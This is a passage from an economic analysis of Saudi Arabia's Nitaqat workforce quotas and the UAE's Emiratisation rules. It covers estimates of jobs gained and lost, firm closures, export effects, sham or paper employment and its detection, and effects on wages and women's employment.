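Firms with no Saudi employees may account for part of the bend. They are always below their quota, so they appear on only one side of the graph. If they were more likely to close for unrelated reasons, closures would have been more common below the quota even without Nitaqat. The check for clustering does not settle this, because Peck left these firms out of it.

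### Jobs added and jobs never created

The kink only measures effects close to the quota. To estimate national totals, Peck used difference-in-differences. This method takes the change at Red and Yellow firms between July 2011 and October 2012, subtracts the change at Green firms in the same industry and size class, and attributes the remainder to Nitaqat. The change at Green firms serves as an estimate of what would have happened at the others without the policy.

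The estimated number of Saudi jobs that Nitaqat added depends heavily on which Green firms are used for comparison. When all Green firms are included, the program appears to have added 258,000, close to the 250,000 that the ministry claimed for its first year. But Green firms that employed more Saudis than they needed lost many of them, probably to firms that needed them to meet their quota. Counting those moves as new jobs would exaggerate the gain, so Peck compared Red and Yellow firms only with Green firms that had at most five Saudis more than they needed. The estimate then fell to 63,000.

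In a separate comparison of new firms, those that opened after July 2011 employed more Saudis than those that opened during that month, which suggests a further 30,000 jobs. This figure is rougher because it uses only a single month of earlier openings and assumes that Nitaqat did not discourage anyone from starting a firm.

| Effect of Nitaqat by October 2012 | Peck's estimate | 90% confidence interval |
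|---|---|---|
| Saudi workers, existing firms | +63,000 | −57,000 to +184,000 |
| Saudi workers, new firms | +30,000 | +15,000 to +45,000 |
| Foreign workers, existing firms | −934,000 | −1,143,000 to −724,000 |
| Foreign workers, new firms | +72,000 | +23,000 to +121,000 |
| All workers, existing firms | −948,000 | −1,204,000 to −693,000 |
| Number of firms | −11,000 | −12,000 to −9,000 |

The interval for Saudi jobs at existing firms includes zero, so this method alone cannot establish that those firms added any. The kink in hiring is better evidence that they did. (The figure for all workers is not the sum of the Saudi and foreign figures because Peck estimated each one separately.)

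Firms never hired most of the 948,000 missing workers. Foreign employment at covered firms rose by about 355,000 over the period, but Peck estimates that it would have risen by 1,217,000 without Nitaqat. The difference of 862,000 reflects 934,000 fewer foreign workers at existing firms and 72,000 more at new ones. Total employment rose by 753,000, but would have risen by about 1.6 million without the quotas. Later accounts make this easy to miss. Cortés's *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force* describes Peck's result as close to 900,000 fewer workers, or 15% of private-sector employment, which sounds like a fall in the number of jobs.

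Peck's totals imply about nine fewer foreign jobs for each Saudi job gained. But the Saudi government did not regard all of this reduction as a loss. The ministry told Jabarti that the country had too many foreign workers and that it wanted to limit recruitment visas, which employers had been requesting in growing numbers.

The 934,000 estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests. It assumes that, without Nitaqat, foreign employment at Red and Yellow firms would have grown as it did at Green firms. Peck could check this assumption for Saudi employment using data from earlier years, when Yellow and Green firms had grown at very similar rates and Red firms slightly more slowly. No such data existed for foreign employment. Nitaqat also helped Green firms hire foreigners by giving them faster visas and the right to recruit from Red and Yellow firms. If this made Green firms grow faster,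 the comparison counts their extra growth as a loss at Red and Yellow firms.

Direct recruitment from penalised firms cannot explain much of the gap. Cortés and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of foreign workers changed firms between 2011 and 2012, and that only 28% of those moved from a firm below its quota to one above. Easier visas for Green firms could explain more of it, though nobody has separated their effect from that of the penalties.

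One way to deal with such spillovers is to compare whole labour markets instead of firms, since a worker who moves between two construction firms in Riyadh stays in the Riyadh construction industry. *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Firm Outcomes* (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan, 2020) compares combinations of region and industry. Markets with more firms below their quota gained more Saudi workers. A market one standard deviation above the average in this respect gained an extra 7% to 14%, so the Saudi jobs did not come only from Saudis moving between firms in the same market. Total employment fell by a statistically significant amount in only one of three versions of the calculation. The evidence that Nitaqat put more Saudis to work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it held back total employment by anything close to 900,000.

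### How many firms closed

Peck's 11,000 closures are only those that Nitaqat caused. They raised the share of covered firms that closed from 19% to 28% over the period. Arab News' *200,000 Nitaqat-hit firms close down* (2014) reports a much higher ministry figure of 200,118 closed Red firms. That total includes firms that would have closed anyway, as well as very small firms, which the scheme covered by then.

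Even the 11,000 may not all have closed. The ministry's records show when a firm left the list of covered firms, which also happened if it merged, registered under a new number or shrank to fewer than ten employees. Over 80% of covered firms had only 10 to 49 employees, so hundreds or thousands must have fallen below ten over the 15 months. Yet only 21 covered firms appear in the data as becoming exempt. Most of the others were presumably counted as exits. This would also explain why 16% of Green firms disappeared from the records but only 4.5% of exempt firms did, even though very small firms normally close more often than larger ones.

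Deliberate shrinking to escape the quota seems to explain little of the increase in exits among Red and Yellow firms. It would have concentrated the extra exits among firms with just over ten employees, but Peck found them spread fairly evenly across firms with 10 to 50 employees. Firms also did not start to bunch at sizes near the cutoff. Ordinary shrinkage may still inflate the number of exits in all the size bands.

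A larger discrepancy remains between the exit rates in Peck's study and those in a 2021 study by Cortés and colleagues, which also used the ministry's data. They found that only 2% of non-exporting firms disappeared in the year to July 2012, and that being below the quota raised this rate by 0.9 percentage points. Applied to the 98,000 firms that started in the Red and Yellow bands, that increase would mean roughly 900 closures, compared with Peck's 11,000. Cortés and colleagues note that their other results closely match Peck's, but they do not explain why exit rates differ. Their study covered a period three months shorter and about half as many firms, which may have been the better-established ones.

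The two studies' estimates are closer when measured as a proportion of the ordinary exit rate. Peck's figures imply that the rate rose by about half, and the other study's increase of 0.9 percentage points is also large relative to an average of 2%. The quotas probably made firms considerably more likely to close, but the number they closed could be anywhere from several hundred to more than ten thousand.

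Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that falling below the quota raised the chance of exit most for the smallest covered firms. The increase was 1.4 percentage points for firms with 10 to 49 employees and less than half a point for those with 500 or more. Construction firms appeared to do somewhat worse than others, though the difference was not significant in the two middle size bands.

### Exporting firms

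None of these figures measure how much firms produced. Cortés and colleagues' 2021 study comes closest because it uses customs records of the value and weight of each firm's exports. They had about 1,100 non-oil exporters, too few for a kink design, so they compared the changes between July 2011 and July 2012 at exporters below their quota with those at exporters above it. Exports in the two groups had followed similar trends in the years before Nitaqat.

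Exporters below their quota became about 1.5 percentage points more likely to disappear, which roughly doubled a very low rate. Those that survived were about 7 percentage points more likely to stop exporting than comparable firms above the quota, 17% of which stopped. Among firms that kept exporting, export value fell by 10% to 13% relative to firms above the quota. That estimate is only marginally significant, and excluding the Platinum firms, which were unusually large exporters, reduces it to 7% or 8%, which could be due to chance. The published version, *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes* (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan, 2023), reports a fall of 10% to 20%.

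The changes in staffing are clearer. Exporters below their quota raised their number of Saudi employees by about 35% and cut their number of foreigners by about 14%. They had started with many more foreigners than Saudis, so their total workforce shrank by 6% or 7% in the main estimates (10% in the summary of the 2021 paper). Their wage bill still rose by 9%.

Most of the extra Saudis had at most a secondary-school education. Employment of this group rose by nearly 30%, compared with 7% or 8% for Saudis with more education, and the average Saudi wage at these firms fell by about 4%. The share of women also rose sharply. These figures cover everyone on the payroll, including anyone employed only on paper.

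Cortés and colleagues lean towards the conclusion that the new workers produced less for their pay than the foreigners they replaced, but their direct evidence for it is weak. Their main estimate is that the value of exports per worker fell by about 6%. This is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. Exports per worker are also an imperfect measure of productivity. A firm that can raise its prices at home but not abroad may respond to higher wages by selling more to Saudi customers, which would lower its exports per worker even if each worker produced as much as before.

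The increase in labour costs is better established. Exporters below their quota paid 9% more in wages for fewer workers and probably sold less abroad. This was a loss for the firms, but for the country part of it was a transfer, because the higher wages went partly to Saudis who might otherwise have had no job.

Exporters coped better than most firms. At non-exporting firms below their quota, the wage bill rose by about 14% and the workforce shrank by about 11%. Cortés and colleagues infer that these firms' output probably fell too, but there are no customs records to check this against.

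### The speed of the change

Nitaqat gave firms little time to adjust. The full penalties applied to Red firms 25 weeks after the launch and to Yellow firms after 38. Peck expects that a slower schedule would have caused fewer closures while preserving many of the gains in Saudi employment. This is plausible, since firms could have waited for foreigners' contracts to end and trained Saudis to replace them. But the ministry applied the same deadlines to every firm in a band, so there is no comparison group that had more time.

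Most of the effects on exporters did not fade as firms had time to adjust, which suggests that the rush was not the main problem. In 2012, surviving firms that had started below their quota were 6 percentage points less likely to export than those that started above, and by 2015 the gap had grown to 14 points. Their shortfall in foreign workers grew from about 17% to 29%. Among firms that still exported, the loss in export value was slightly larger in 2013 and 2014 than in the first year, though only marginally significant.

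In the longer-run estimates by Cortés and colleagues, firms that started below their quota were no more likely than other firms to have closed, and by 2015 they were slightly less likely, although the paper describes the early effects as persistent. The estimated effect on total employment was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Later policies make it harder to isolate Nitaqat's effects after 2012. In 2013 the government introduced a levy on foreign workers, which cost firms more if they employed many foreigners. Cortés and colleagues adjusted for this and still found lasting effects, but they acknowledge that Nitaqat may not explain all the later changes. Introducing the quotas more slowly might have saved some firms from closing in 2012. It would have done less for exporters whose foreign customers would not accept higher prices, because those firms would have faced the same wages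 once the quotas applied in full.

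## Employees on paper and other ways round a quota

Every estimate of the Saudi jobs that Nitaqat created is a count of registrations. The ministry could see that a firm had a person on its payroll and paid their social insurance, but not whether that person did any work. Some of the extra jobs may therefore have existed only on paper.

Much of what firms do in response to a quota is lawful. The construction firm from the previous section has 5 Saudis, 95 foreigners and a quota of 6%. It can adjust lawfully by hiring two more Saudis, dismissing 17 foreigners or closing. If the law lets it move those 17 foreigners to a contractor who sends them back to the same building site, it avoids the quota within the rules. Its Saudi share rises to 6%, but no Saudi gains a job. It commits fraud if it pays two Saudis for the use of their names without expecting them to work.

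### Why paper employment pays

Until about the end of 2012, the Saudi social insurance agency accepted registered salaries as low as 1,500 riyals ($400) a month. Two paper employees would have cost the construction firm 3,000 riyals a month plus insurance contributions. Without them, it would have lost the right to renew its foreign workers' visas, and eventually most of its workforce. The paper employees were cheaper than the penalties if the firm earned more than about 3,000 riyals a month.

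Paying someone to stay at home can cost a firm less than hiring them to work, because a person may lend their name for much less than they would want for a full week's work. A real employee can also bring costs beyond the salary. A firm with no women on its staff, for example, would have needed a separate workspace for the first one it hired.

The government then made paper employees more expensive. A Saudi now had to earn 3,000 riyals to count as a full employee, and one earning 1,500 counted as half. But according to Cortés and colleagues, the state also paid up to half of a Saudi recruit's salary for two years, to a maximum of 2,000 riyals a month. A firm that claimed this subsidy for a paper employee would again have paid only 1,500 riyals.

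The shadow price, λ, shows how much a firm can afford to spend on faking. If q is the quota, each human hour on the books is worth λ(1 − q) to the firm, whether or not anyone works it. Faking therefore pays when

s + pF < λ(1 − q)

where s is the salary that the firm does not get back, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty, all per hour. In the invented industry with a 30% quota, the limit is $25.20 when AI costs $4 but only $7 when it costs $30. As the work that replaces people gets cheaper, firms can pay more for false registrations and still come out ahead, so a penalty that once deterred them may stop working.

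### Evidence from Saudi Arabia

A survey of Saudi employers that Sadi published in 2013 is often cited as evidence that paper employment was common. Peck reports that the managers surveyed mostly expected Nitaqat to raise Saudi employment but worried that firms were hiring Saudis to meet quotas rather than for meaningful work. Cortés and colleagues go further, writing that most employers surveyed admitted to hiring Saudis just to fill quotas.

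Neither description gives a rate of paper employment. Every binding quota makes firms hire people they otherwise would not, and those people may still work full time. Peck also cites Sadi for reports that some firms paid Saudis a minimum wage just to register their identity numbers. That is clearly fraud, but "some firms" could mean a handful or thousands. Firms that do this also have good reason to avoid surveys or lie in them.

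Miller and colleagues looked for paper employees in the social insurance records. They use the term "ghost employment" for a range of practices. A firm may use a person's identity number without their knowledge or pay them a small fee for it. At the other extreme, a worker draws the full registered salary but does no meaningful work.

Their test relies on the fact that firms have little reason to advance the careers of "ghosts", people employed only on paper. They classed a new worker as "active" if, within 24 months of first appearing in the records, the worker changed firms, changed occupation, got a raise or earned more than the minimum wage. They did not count raises from 1,500 to 3,000 riyals after January 2013, because the new rule gave firms a reason to grant those to ghosts too.

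About 58% of men and 47% of women were active. The rest were not all ghosts, because many real employees go two years without a raise or a new job, and firms often fail to record promotions. The change over time is more informative. If Nitaqat had led firms to register many ghosts, the active share should have dropped sharply among people hired after it began, but it fell only slightly. After Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, education and marital status, the active share among women rose steadily. They conclude that ghost employment did not worsen after Nitaqat, either overall or among women.

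If ghosts had gone from none to 10% of newly hired men, and none of them were active, the male share would have fallen from 58% to about 52%. A much larger surge in ghosts would be hard to miss with this test, but a surge of a few percentage points could produce a fall as slight as the one Miller and colleagues found.

Nitaqat may also have hidden some ghosts from the test by increasing demand for real Saudi workers. Cortés and colleagues found that 13% of Saudis changed firms between 2011 and 2012. If the quotas caused many of these moves, they raised the active share among real workers, which could have offset a rise in ghosts. The test would also miss anyone who was paid more than the minimum wage for doing nothing, or whose registration moved to a firm that offered more for it. The test's result is therefore good evidence against a huge rise in minimum-wage ghosts, but not against smaller-scale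 paper employment.

### Sham hiring in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates also has a nationality quota, under a policy called Emiratisation. Companies with 50 or more workers must raise the share of citizens in their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to reach 10% by 2026. The labour ministry (MoHRE) publishes counts of "fake Emiratisation", which it defines as employment in name only, with a contract that is formally complete but lacks the essentials of a real working relationship (MoHRE, 2025). *UAE cracks down on fake Emiratisation* (Khalil, 2026) lists those essentials as a real wage, real work and subordination to the employer.

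The ministry found 377 cases of fake Emiratisation at 266 companies in the first half of 2026, according to *UAE cracks down on 377 fake Emiratisation cases* (Al Amir, 2026). It had found 405 in the same months of 2025. *Record milestone* (Ata, 2026) reports that more than 190,000 Emiratis worked in the private sector in July 2026, so over six months the ministry detected about one sham job for every 500 Emiratis in private-sector jobs. The ministry describes the practice as limited.

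We can't tell from these counts how many jobs are shams, because nobody knows what fraction the inspectors find. If they find one in ten, about 2% of Emirati jobs in the private sector are fake, but the share rises to about 20% if they find only one in a hundred. The ratio of cases to workers also depends on the period. Virgin Radio Dubai's *Over 1300 firms caught breaking Emiratisation rules* gives an earlier running total of 2,170 cases since mid-2022. Just over 97,000 Emiratis worked for private firms at the time of that report, or 45 for every case.

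The number of cases also depends on how often inspectors visit firms and what they look for. Arabian Business reports about 285,000 visits in the first half of 2025, and Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE reports 15% drop in labour law violations* (2026) gives about 212,000 for the first half of 2026. Gulf News' *MOHRE detects 571 ghost employees and 52 establishments violating recruitment rules* (2025) gives totals for the first nine months of 2025, and subtracting the first-half figures gives the third quarter.

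| Period | Sham jobs detected | Inspection visits | Cases per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 405 | 285,000 | 1.4 |
| July–September 2025 | 166 | 305,000 | 0.5 |
| January–June 2026 | 377 | 212,000 | 1.8 |

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, cases fell by 7% but visits fell by 26%, so inspectors found more sham jobs per visit. That does not prove that fraud increased. The visits cover all of labour law, including unpaid wages and workers' housing, and most have nothing to do with Emirati staff. The ministry also uses risk indicators to choose which firms to visit, and better targeting would raise the number of cases per visit even if fraud stayed the same.

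Official figures for the 2025 decline also differ. MoHRE's *AI-Driven Governance Systems Consolidate UAE’s Position as Global Benchmark* (2026) reports a 62% drop, but this combines sham jobs with other breaches of the Emiratisation rules. Khalil reports that the number of companies caught employing citizens only on paper fell by 358, or 34.5%, which implies a fall from about 1,040 to 680. To estimate the true rate of sham employment, the ministry would have to check in person whether a random sample of registered Emiratis worked, including those at firms it did not suspect.

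The penalties are heavy but may not outweigh the savings. UAE Government's *Emiratis employment in private sector* describes a charge for each unfilled quota place. Firms began paying it in 2023, at 6,000 dirhams (about $1,630) a month for places they had missed in 2022, and the rate rises by 1,000 dirhams a year. For 2026 it is 10,000 dirhams a month, or 120,000 a year, as Gulf News reported. The minimum salary for an Emirati is 6,000 dirhams a month. A firm that pays this salary to someone who never comes to work, instead of paying the charge, therefore saves 4,000 dirhams a month, or 48,000 a year, before pension contributions.

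The National's *More than 400 fake Emiratisation cases detected in first half of year* (2025) gives the fine as 20,000 to 100,000 dirhams per case. With a 20,000-dirham fine, a firm would still save money if inspectors caught it after a full year. With a 100,000-dirham fine, it would save money on average if its chance of being caught within the year was less than 48%. It would save more if the supposed employee handed back part of the salary, or if the firm benefited from the state's wage support for Emiratis.

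In addition to any fines, the ministry can refer firms to prosecutors and move them to the lowest category in its classification of companies. Dubai's courts treat sham hiring as a crime against public funds, Ata reports in *Fake Emiratisation jobs classified as fraud, says Dubai Courts*. One company that registered 113 citizens in fictitious roles in 2024 had to pay 10 million dirhams, or about 88,000 per citizen, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2025).

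### Changing size, industry or staff

Firms can also reduce what the quota requires of them without faking any jobs. Nitaqat initially exempted firms with fewer than ten employees, which gave a firm of 16 a reason to split into two firms of eight. There is no build-up of firms just below ten employees in Peck's data, which is good evidence that few firms cut their staff from eleven to nine. It is weaker evidence about splitting, because a firm that divided into two companies of five or six would not appear near the threshold. Peck also cites research by Tran on Malaysia, where firms stayed inefficiently small to avoid a regulation that applied above a certain size. Employers elsewhere may therefore respond to a threshold more than Saudi employers seem to have.

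The Saudi ministry made splitting a firm less useful by adding together the employees of all its branches in the same line of business. A firm with three bakeries of 30 employees each counted as one firm with 90, which put it in a size class that usually had a higher quota. But Miller and colleagues note that branches registered with labour offices in different regions counted separately. A company with 40 employees in Riyadh and 40 in Dammam would have counted as two small firms instead of one medium-sized firm.

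The choice of industry also mattered. Peck describes an owner with a jewellery shop that employs 12 people and a clothing shop that employs 60. If the owner registered them separately, each shop had the quota for its own trade and size. Registering them together created a single firm of 72 with the stricter of the two quotas, 20% for jewellery rather than 17% for clothing. The clothing shop would then have needed about two more Saudis. Owners could instead register as a conglomerate, a category with its own quota.

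Firms could appeal once against their initial classification. Some also persuaded the ministry that it was holding dissimilar businesses to the same target, and it increased the number of industries from 41 to 52, for instance by dividing road haulage into long-distance and city trucking. The new categories may have made the quotas more realistic, but they also gave firms more boundaries to argue over. Nobody has measured how many firms moved to an easier category without changing what they did.

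Some employees counted more than once towards the quota. A construction firm that hired four disabled Saudis, who counted as four workers each, and four former prisoners, who counted as two each, would have been credited with 24 Saudis, enough to meet a 6% quota with a workforce of 400. Only eight of those 400 people, or 2%, would actually have been Saudi. The ministry presumably wanted firms to give real jobs to people who struggle to find work, but the rule also made false registrations more valuable, since a disabled Saudi employed only on paper could count as four workers.

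Outsourcing is harder to trace because the ministry's records identified a worker's registered employer, not where they worked. A firm that moved its foreign cleaners to a contractor would have looked like one that had cut its foreign staff. The contractor would have had its own quota, so outsourcing would have helped most when the contractor's industry had a lower quota.

### What official records can catch

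Saudi Arabia and the Emirates both check employers' claims against records the employers do not control. Saudi Arabia used social insurance and visa records. No Saudi could be registered full-time at two firms, so a firm could not count another firm's full-time employee as its own.

An employer in the UAE who hires an Emirati must obtain a work permit, sign a contract, pay the salary through the state's Wages Protection System and register the worker for a pension, according to the UAE Government's *Emiratis' employment in the private sector*. From July 2026, Emiratis paid less than the minimum salary no longer count towards the quota (Akhter and Mustafa, 2026, *The MoHRE has raised the minimum wage for Emirati citizens*).

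Such checks make it difficult to invent an employee or claim one who receives no salary. They are much less effective when a real person agrees to the arrangement, because that person can have a valid permit and a contract, receive a monthly bank transfer, and then return some of the money in cash. An Emirati newspaper report, *بعمولة 3500 درهم.. وسطاء «التوطين الصوري» يُغرون باحثين عن عمل* (الحمادي, 2026), describes brokers who recruit job seekers, especially women, for such posts. The contract shows a salary of 6,000 dirhams, and the broker takes a commission of 3,500 for each person. A lawyer in the report says investigators also look at whether the employee comes to the workplace and what tasks they perform.

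Disability quotas, which require employers to fill a share of posts with disabled people, have led to false counts. In August 2018 Japan's labour ministry disclosed that 27 of 33 national government bodies had together overstated their number of disabled employees by about 3,460. Disabled people made up about 1.2% of their staff, not the 2.5% they had reported. Many of the people they had wrongly counted were employees who did real work but had no qualifying disability. The bodies had often not asked for a disability certificate, so checking names against certificates would have exposed most of the error.

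The same check would not expose a common fraud in China, where employers must generally fill at least 1.5% of posts with disabled people or pay a levy. Some firms put people with genuine disability certificates on the payroll, pay them a small wage and make social insurance contributions for them, on the understanding that they stay at home and do no work. Chinese speakers call this "affiliated" employment (*guakao*).

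To find such cases, inspectors have to visit workplaces or rely on someone to tell them. Unlike workers whose wages are withheld, paper employees are paid to keep quiet. The Emirati ministry asks citizens to report sham jobs, and its head of inspection, Al Nassi (2024), writes in *Fake Emiratisation* that people who accept them can be penalised along with the companies. Under the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Decision of 2025 Regarding Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025), a citizen who repeats the violation loses all benefits from the state's Emirati employment programme. These penalties may discourage people from taking a sham job, but they also give anyone who already has one a reason not to report it.

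## Whether citizens were better off

A Saudi who gets a genuine job gains, but Saudis as a whole may still have lost, because other Saudis own the firms and buy what they sell. Citizens' welfare includes employment, pay and the kind of work people do, as well as consumer prices, the public finances and social changes such as women's entry into private firms. Researchers have measured employment and pay fairly well, women's hiring with some care, and the kind of work in part. There seems to be no estimate of Nitaqat's effect on consumer prices, and no evaluation that combines all these effects.

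In the broadest assessment, a 2021 study from Harvard's Growth Lab, Lopesciolo and colleagues conclude that the quotas' unintended consequences "far outweighed the benefits over time". However, they don't express the consequences and benefits in a common unit, and much of their evidence consists of trends, with no estimate of what would have happened without the quotas.

### Employment from 2011 to 2026

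In the Labour Ministry's data, the number of Saudis in private-sector jobs doubled in about 15 months from June 2011. By April 2017 it had grown by 233%, compared with 58% for foreigners. Social insurance records show a smaller rise of about 34% between 2011 and 2012. Some of the doubling may therefore reflect firms registering Saudis who already worked for them, and others who were employed only on paper.

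Unemployment among Saudis barely changed in those years, from 12.4% in 2011 to 11.5% in 2015 and 12.8% in 2017. The rate leaves out people who are neither working nor looking for work, and more Saudis had started looking. The change was clearest among women. The share of working-age Saudi women with jobs rose from 9% in 2011 to 14% in 2017, while the share who were unemployed rose from 5% to 6%. Men's employment also grew, but Lopesciolo and colleagues found that the growth mostly followed a trend that had begun long before the quotas.

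The large fall in unemployment came a decade after Nitaqat began. The rate was still 11.3% in the second quarter of 2021, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Unemployment Rate Drops in Labor Market* (2021). Narayanan's *Saudi Arabia unemployment falls to 3% as labor market expands* (2026) reports that it reached 7% by the end of 2024, six years ahead of the government's target date, and that the target is now 5% by 2030. The latest figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 6.5%, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية in *وظائف قياسية للسعوديين وبطالة 6.5% قرب الأدنى رغم توترات المنطقة* (2026), which also reports a record 2.65 million Saudis in private-sector jobs.

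These figures make the recent improvement look larger than it was. The table compares them with mid-2022 figures from Arab News' *Saudi unemployment rate drops to 9.7% in Q2* (2022). The share in work is the participation rate multiplied by the proportion of participants who have a job.

| Saudis of working age | Second quarter 2022 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's unemployment rate | 4.7% | 4.8% |
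| Women's unemployment rate | 19.3% | 9.6% |
| Men working or looking for work | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Women working or looking for work | 35.6% | 33.7% |
| Men in work | 64.3% | 60.8% |
| Women in work | 28.7% | 30.5% |

(The newspaper attaches the 2026 unemployment rates to the wrong sexes. Ata (2026), in *Saudi unemployment falls to 6.4% in Q1 2026*, gives 9% for women in the previous quarter, so the 9.6% must be theirs.)

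Women's unemployment rate halved, but only about half of that drop came from more women having jobs. Out of every 100 women of working age, 3.6 fewer were unemployed, while 1.7 more were in work and 1.9 more had stopped looking or never started. The share of men in work fell. Overall, a slightly smaller share of Saudis had a job in 2026 than in 2022, even though unemployment had dropped from 9.7% to 6.5%. Revisions to the survey could explain some of the difference, but a lower unemployment rate does not make citizens who have given up looking for work better off.

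The growth in private-sector jobs over roughly the same period is harder to explain. *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026), by the Saudi investment firm Jadwa Investment, reports that they rose from fewer than 2 million in 2021 to 2.55 million at the end of 2025. Population growth accounts for part of this increase. Saudis may also have moved from government jobs to private ones, or firms may have registered people who do not really work. Lopesciolo and colleagues are inconsistent on this last possibility. In one footnote they accept the finding that ghost employment did not worsen after Nitaqat. In another they say that comparing insurance records with the household survey showed that a significant percentage of registered women were registered only to fill quotas.

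### How much of this the quotas caused

Researchers have a credible estimate of what would have happened without the policy only for the first year or so. Lopesciolo and colleagues summarise Peck's main estimate as showing that the policy accounted for 63,000 of 169,000 new jobs, which would leave almost two-thirds to economic growth and other causes. There is no comparable estimate for the fall in unemployment since 2021. Semafor's *Gulf countries push nationals to take private sector jobs* (2026) presents that fall as a result of the policy, but the economy was also booming.

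Jadwa Investment credits both economic growth and quotas for the rise in Saudi employment. Output outside the oil industry grew by an average of 6% a year between 2023 and 2025. The firm says that new quotas covering 269 professions mostly explain the large increases in Saudi employment in health, education and administrative services, but it does not compare these professions with similar ones that had no new quota. Employers were also hiring foreigners. In 2025 the private sector added about 140,000 Saudis, while the number of foreign workers rose by a million.

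Growth and quotas also reinforce each other. A firm that wants more foreign workers during a boom must hire more Saudis to stay above its quota, while a shrinking firm has no such reason to hire them. The same rule could therefore create many jobs for citizens in 2024 and few in 2018. Dividing the credit between growth and quotas would be somewhat arbitrary even with perfect data.

Saudi Arabia's experience in the late 2010s shows that the number of foreign workers who leave is a poor estimate of the number of jobs citizens gain. The government raised its fees on foreign workers steeply from 2017 and tightened the quotas in September of that year. By June 2019 the private sector had 2.2 million fewer foreign workers than in January 2017, but employment of Saudis rose for only a few months. Most of the foreigners who left were among the lowest paid, in jobs that few Saudis would have taken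 at that wage. The economy was also weak, so the episode does not prove that quotas had stopped working.

Social reform probably mattered most for Saudi women's labour force participation. Peck's *What Enables Firms to Hire Women?* reports that participation rose slowly from 10.1% in 2000 to 19.6% in 2018, then reached 35.6% by mid-2022. The government lifted its ban on women driving in June 2018, at the start of that jump, and promoted women's employment in other ways under its Vision 2030 programme. A second wage-support scheme for Saudis in private jobs began in 2019. Participation did not jump in this way when the Nitaqat quotas began, although women's employment in private firms did start to rise sharply then.

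### Pay and the kind of work

Saudis who already had private-sector experience did well at first, because firms suddenly needed Saudis and few had a work record. Between 2011 and 2012 their median pay rose by 22% for those with primary schooling, 25% for those with secondary schooling and 30% for graduates. But newcomers with primary or secondary schooling started at median wages 29% and 25% below what Saudis with the same schooling had earned in 2011. For graduates the gap was 4%.

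A low starting wage may still be a large gain for someone who would otherwise have earned nothing. Pay at the bottom rose when the ministry began counting Saudis in full only if they earned at least 3,000 riyals a month. Almost 40% of Saudis in the private sector earned less than that in 2012, and fewer than 10% did after the change. Lopesciolo and colleagues think the threshold probably discouraged further hiring, though they could not separate its effect from that of the quotas.

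The new jobs were concentrated in industries that had employed few Saudis. Construction firms hired 40% of the Saudis who entered the private sector in 2012. Many of them worked in offices. Clerks in construction firms made up 13.5% of all first-time workers that year, up from 5.5% in 2010. These may have been decent jobs, but fewer led to skilled work than a government hoping to diversify its economy would have wanted.

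Employers with many Saudi staff came to rely on them less. The median firm with more than 20% Saudi staff cut that share by 8.4 percentage points in a year, while the median firm with less than 10% raised it by 3.5 points. Lopesciolo and colleagues found no similar pattern in the year before Nitaqat. They attribute the change to the scheme's design, which let firms well above their quota hire foreigners away from penalised firms, while the penalised firms bid up Saudis' pay. The number of Saudis still grew in every broad sector, but their share fell in finance, mining, utilities and social services, where more of the jobs were skilled.

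### Women's hiring

The most persuasive evidence of a social gain concerns women. The number of Saudi women working in the private sector grew from about 56,000 in 2010 to 606,000 by the end of 2017. Their share of Saudi private-sector employees rose from 10% in 2011 to 27% in 2015. Miller and colleagues argue that the quotas caused much of this early rise by pushing firms to pay the one-off cost of employing both sexes.

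Suppose a firm would have to spend 60,000 riyals on the separate workspace, prayer room and entrance that the law required for female employees. It expects to gain 10,000 riyals for each woman it hires, because it can find better candidates among men and women than among men alone. If women are the best candidates for 26% of its posts and it has 10 vacancies, it expects to hire 2.6 women and gain 26,000 riyals. That is less than the facilities cost, so it recruits only men. If a quota makes it fill 30 posts with Saudis, it expects to hire 7.8 women and gain 78,000 riyals, so it builds the facilities. The next time it has 10 vacancies, it will consider women for those too, because it has already paid for the facilities.

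Miller and colleagues estimate that about 65% of firms in their data faced costs high enough to keep them all-male. As the model predicts, 26% of a firm's new recruits were women six months after it hired its first woman, about the same share as at similar firms that had employed women all along. A slow change in managers' attitudes would have produced a gradual rise.

The quotas provided a second test. Before Nitaqat began, all-male firms that were below their quota in 2011 had followed similar trends to those above it. Afterwards, the firms below their quota hired more Saudis than those above it, were more likely to start employing women and recruited a larger share of women. The difference was about the size that the model predicted. Miller and colleagues found no sign that male employees objected to female colleagues, such as men leaving or receiving higher pay after the first woman arrived.

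If firms responded only to current wages and quotas, every effect of the quota would disappear when the government repealed it. An economist who assumed this would miss any lasting gain from these one-off investments. Firms in the study that had employed women before tended to keep doing so, but the quotas stayed in force, so none of these firms faced a repeal.

The government could also have lowered the barrier without a quota. Its own rules on segregated workplaces imposed some of these costs, and it could have relaxed them or paid for the alterations. Relaxing the rules would have removed only part of the cost, because customers and employees might still have expected separate facilities. Even so, the quota forced private firms to pay for a change that the state could have made cheaper.

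### Waiting for a government job

Many Saudis preferred government work, which paid roughly 50% more than private work in 2014. A person who expects a government post may sensibly turn down a private job, so creating private vacancies does not necessarily reduce unemployment. In *Nationalization of the private sector labor force, quotas, matching and public jobs*, Durand-Lasserve (2022) built two models of the Saudi labour market to examine how this behaviour affects quotas and wage subsidies.

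In the first model, wages adjust until firms want to hire as many people as want to work, so anyone without a job has in effect declined the going wage. The second model is more realistic because finding a job takes time, and jobseekers choose whether to look in the public or the private sector. According to KAPSARC, the Saudi research centre that published an earlier version, some people hold back from searching for private work because they hope to get a public job.

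A wage subsidy creates more jobs in the second model than in the first. In the first, higher demand for Saudis raises their pay, which uses up some of the subsidy. In the second, the appeal of public-sector jobs already keeps private pay high, and that pay rises less as employment grows, so more of the subsidy goes towards extra hiring.

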